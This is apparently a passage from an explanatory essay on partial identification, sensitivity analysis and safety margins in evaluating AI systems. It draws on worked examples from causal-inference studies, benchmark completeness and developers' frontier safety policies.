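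The conservative bounds are worst-case bounds. They are an example of partial identification, which means finding the range of values consistent with the data and assumptions. The online textbook *Sensitivity Analysis and Robustness Checks* credits such bounds to a 1990 paper by Manski.

An evaluator who drops the unscored runs gets 20/85, or 23.5%. This assumes that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which may be wrong if long runs crash more often and the agent needs long runs to solve hard tasks. The evaluator could instead assume only, for example, that the crashed runs would have succeeded at most twice as often as the others. That adds about 7 successes and gives an upper bound of 27%.

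Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 independent runs, an approximate 95% interval around the worst-case range goes from 12% to 44%. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, it would go from 19% to 36%. More runs can't narrow the interval below 15 points, but determining the results of 10 of the 15 crashed runs would shrink the worst-case range to 5 points.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

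Worst-case bounds on a causal effect are often too wide to be useful, like the range from −34 to +66 percentage points for the software teams. Researchers can narrow them by assuming that confounding is limited, which is a weaker assumption than no confounding. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how much a conclusion changes as they relax an assumption.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed such an analysis for linear regression. Suppose a study of coding agents didn't measure the teams' experience. Let R²_D be the share of the remaining variation in agent use that experience would explain, after adjustment for everything the study did measure. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in output that it would explain, after adjustment for agent use as well. The size of the bias is

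|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × SE × √df

where SE is the standard error of the estimate and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the regression.

The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome (R²_D and R²_Y) that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) illustrates it with a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. Those injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace. The robustness value is 13.9%, but a confounder that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would make the result statistically insignificant.

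Researchers can judge whether 13.9% is a lot by comparing the hidden confounder with a variable they measured. A confounder as strong as gender would lower the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would lower it to 0.03. But a confounder only a fifth as strong as the refugees' home village would reverse the estimate's sign. Cinelli and colleagues think a confounder even that strong is unlikely, because the attackers singled out certain villages and the home village also explains most of the differences in attitudes towards peace. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of the setting rather than on the formula.

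A large dataset does little to reduce bias from confounding. As the number of observations grows, the standard error shrinks, but SE × √df stays about the same, and so does the bias. Suppose a company finds in a million usage records that people who use AI complete more work, and the estimate is ten times its standard error. The robustness value is about 1%, which means that a confounder explaining 1% of the remaining variation in both AI use and output could account for the entire result.

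*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the method to treatments assigned to whole groups, as when a firm gives AI to some teams and not others. A common alternative is to measure how strong omitted variables must be to make an effect exactly zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) shows that this can be misleading, because much weaker omitted variables can reverse the effect's sign.

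No measure determines how much confounding researchers should allow for. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the data alone can't even refute the assumption of no bias. Researchers have to rely on what they know about the setting, and how best to use that knowledge is an open problem, according to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025).

### An allowance for an imperfect instrument

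*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) relaxes the exclusion restriction in a similar way. It lets the instrument have a direct effect δ on the outcome and calculates the estimate for each plausible δ. By the bias formula given earlier, each δ shifts the estimate by δ divided by the first-stage coefficient.

In the AI licence example, the offer raised grades by 5 points and AI use by 50 percentage points, giving an estimate of 10 points. Suppose the offer might also have changed grades directly, by between −0.5 points (from time lost to a briefing) and +1 point (from extra motivation). The effect of AI on compliers is then between (5 − 1)/0.5 = 8 and (5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 11 points. With a first stage of 0.1, the same allowance would give a range 15 points wide. Conley and colleagues tried the method on three economic questions, and in two of them the results stayed informative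 even when they relaxed the restriction substantially.

Researchers usually choose the range for δ by judgement. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, instead estimate the direct effect in a group whose treatment the instrument doesn't change. For example, some of the firm's staff might work for clients who forbid AI. If an offer still raises their grades by 0.6 points, the direct effect seems to be 0.6, and the estimate for compliers falls from 10 to 8.8. This assumes the direct effect is the same for compliers, which could be wrong if an offer that people can't use frustrates them.

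### A bound with a known answer

Researchers can check a bound against a known answer from a job-training experiment. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to training or to a control group. In 1978, the trained men earned $1,794 more on average than the men in the control group.

Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, replaced the control group with men from a national survey, as if there had been no experiment. After adjustment for age, education, marital status and ethnicity, the trainees earned over $5,000 less than these men. (The gain of $1,070 mentioned earlier comes from a different analysis of the programme.)

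To measure the confounding, Rohde and Hazlett looked at earnings in 1975, before the training. Training can't have affected those earnings, so any gap that remained after adjustment must have come from confounders. They then assumed that confounding in 1978 was k times as strong as in 1975, on a common scale. Their published results imply

effect ≈ −$5,926 + $9,354 × k

If k is 0, there was no confounding and the training greatly reduced earnings. Rohde and Hazlett argue that k should be below 1, because people often join such programmes just after losing income and some would have recovered anyway. They also think k was probably above 0.5, because some of the reasons for low earnings persist. Values of k between 0.5 and 1 give an effect between −$1,249 and +$3,428, a range that contains the experimental result.

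The range includes zero, so a government couldn't conclude from it whether the training works. It is still far better than a precise estimate with the wrong sign. But Rohde and Hazlett knew the experimental result when they argued for their range of k, so the check wasn't blind. Ordinary difference-in-differences came closer, at $2,087, but only because two violations of its assumptions happened to offset each other.

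The same approach works for the Lisbon and Oslo offices, where Lisbon's lead grew from 5 to 11 tasks a month. If the lead without the agent could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times the original 5, the effect is between 3.5 and 8.5 tasks rather than exactly 6.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Transfer error is harder to bound because the data needed to measure it often don't exist yet. Mansouri and Arai simulated a benchmark that misses part of what matters in deployment. They used conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from past errors so that the interval contains a chosen share of new cases, here 95%. The intervals contained the benchmark outcome 94.98% of the time but the deployment outcome only 10.07% of the time. When they used deployment outcomes to set the width, the intervals contained the deployment outcome 94.42% of the time.

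They also derive a limit on how far the deployment outcome can be from its prediction:

|outcome − prediction| ≤ e + R × g

Here e is the error in what the benchmark measures, g is the size of the part of the outcome that the benchmark misses, and R is how much systems can differ in that part. A more accurate benchmark score can reduce e to zero without changing R × g. In the simulation with the largest g, even a benchmark with no error settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

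The 10% coverage depends on how Mansouri and Arai built the simulation, so it shows how badly a valid interval can fail on a different outcome but not how badly it usually fails. To use the formula, an evaluator also has to choose R, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores. Validation in deployment could provide a value, but only for systems similar to those already deployed.

### Which limit is the conservative one?

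The conservative limit depends on what the estimate is for:

| Claim | Conservative limit | An error that would make the claim too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| A model can't do a dangerous task | Upper limit on its success rate | Weak elicitation |
| A model helps its users | Lower limit on the benefit | Contamination of the benchmark |
| A safeguard stops attacks | Lower limit on the share it stops | Attackers who adapt to the safeguard |

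If a safeguard stops 98 of 100 independent attacks, for example, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 94%. If a trial finds that a model changes novices' success rate by between −2 and +15 percentage points, a conservative danger assessment should allow for an increase of 15 points, even though it would be accurate to report "no significant effect".

Whether a correction is cautious depends on how the estimate will be used. Suppose an audit such as CleanScore finds that contamination may have raised a model's score by up to 11 points. A buyer could reasonably subtract all 11, but an evaluator checking for a dangerous ability shouldn't subtract any.

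To account for weak elicitation, the evaluator should raise the upper limit of the interval and leave the lower limit unchanged. If an agent succeeds in 10% of runs, better prompts or tools might raise that to 30%, but they wouldn't change the successes already recorded.

### Do safety frameworks derive their margins?

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to meet their legal obligations. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that safeguards fail. The developer must describe the margin to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions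 in which its justification would no longer hold. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, deals with progress between tests mainly by setting when Anthropic assesses risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and any internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

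Some of the policy's thresholds contain numbers. One way models can reach the threshold for automated AI research is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But the policy's rules for assessing and reporting risk set no numerical margin below the thresholds and no fixed allowance for weak elicitation. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

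Both documents therefore leave the size of the margin to the developer's judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the policy's third version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now seeks some external review of its Risk Reports by people who know how evaluations can mislead. Such review may expose a poor judgement, but it doesn't provide a formula for setting the margin. OpenAI made a similar judgement about Astra when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

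A developer could try to derive a margin from its own record. Suppose it retests its older models a year later with the best tools then available, and notes how much each score rises. If the next model is as likely as any of the n earlier ones to show the largest rise, the chance that its rise exceeds all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). With three earlier models, a margin equal to the largest rise so far has a 25% chance of being too small. To lower that chance to 5%, the developer would need 19 comparable earlier models. A developer that makes a few models a year, each by a somewhat different method, can't collect that many, so it has to rely partly on judgement.

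A margin for progress between tests has the same weakness. If scores on a test of dangerous tasks rise by 2 points a month and the next test is six months away, the developer should act when a model is within 12 points of the threshold. But if the pace of progress doubles, roughly as Epoch AI found for general capabilities after April 2024, a new model could cross the threshold after three months. A developer that tests more often needs a smaller margin and relies less on the forecast.

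### When the evidence leaves a decision open

Mansouri and Arai call a benchmark complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same results warrant the same decision. Suppose two support agents both resolve 85% of test tickets, but only one can safely issue refunds. A company can't determine which agent to trust with refunds from these results, or from any average, ranking or confidence interval calculated from them. It needs another measurement or an additional assumption.

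Many real datasets fail this test. Tox21 records the results of toxicity tests on chemical compounds. Mansouri and Arai grouped compounds that had identical results on seven tests, and checked whether each group also had identical results on an eighth. They put the share of mixed cases at 97.9%. But one compound with a different result is enough to make a group mixed. Predicting each group's majority result was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds, so a decision can be likely to be right even when the evidence doesn't determine it.

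Whether to collect more evidence therefore depends on what it costs. Mansouri and Arai tried a rule that decides immediately only if a group contains at least 50 known compounds and all of them agree. Otherwise, it runs the eighth test. The rule cut wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%, but it ran the extra test on more than 99% of compounds. It is worthwhile only if

cost of one extra test < (wrong decisions avoided / extra tests) × cost of one wrong decision

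which means that a test has to cost less than 1.18% of a wrong decision. In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, following the majority gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time, and the break-even cost was 20.7%. For dangerous AI capabilities, the missing measurement may be unavailable at any acceptable price.

### Do wide bounds paralyse decisions?

Rohde and Hazlett accept that their method may often produce ranges too wide to be informative. They call this "a feature not a bug" because a wide range shows how little the data and defensible assumptions establish. That is a good answer for a scientist, who can leave a question open, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

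A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a developer's rule requires stronger security once an agent succeeds in more than 10% of runs, the range of 12% to 44% from the earlier example triggers that requirement, because even its lower end is above 10%.

If the range includes the threshold, the developer can compare how much it could lose from each choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and, without it, the expected damage is $10 million times the success rate. For success rates from 20% to 35%, the expected damage is $2 million to $3.5 million. Installing the safeguard could waste up to $1 million, while omitting it could lose up to $0.5 million more than installing it. A developer that wants to limit its largest possible regret would omit it. If the expected damage were $20 million times the success rate, the safeguard would pay for itself anywhere in the range. Mansouri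 and Arai propose a related rule, which accepts an action if it is never worse than the best alternative by more than a set amount. A developer may also be able to postpone the decision to gather evidence, as in the ship, test or kill rule.

Analysts can also be too cautious when they combine worst cases. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies four uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers, the help they get from a model, the share of attacks that safeguards miss, and the damage per attack. If each quantity's upper 95% limit is twice its best guess, multiplying the four limits gives 2⁴ = 16 times the best guess for the risk. But if the four uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the upper 95% limit for the risk is only 4 times the best guess. The true risk would exceed the 16-fold figure in about one in 2,000 cases, although a reader might assume it would do so in one in 20.

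The stacked figure can be right if the errors have a common cause. Weak elicitation, for instance, could lead an evaluator to underestimate both how much a model helps attackers and how easily it gets past safeguards. If the estimates of all four quantities were too low by the same proportion, 16 would be the correct limit. An analyst should therefore keep the best guesses separate from their ranges, state how the errors are related, and apply a margin once, at the end. If every team adds its own margin without saying so, nobody can tell how cautious the final figure is, and the company may hold back a useful model as a result.
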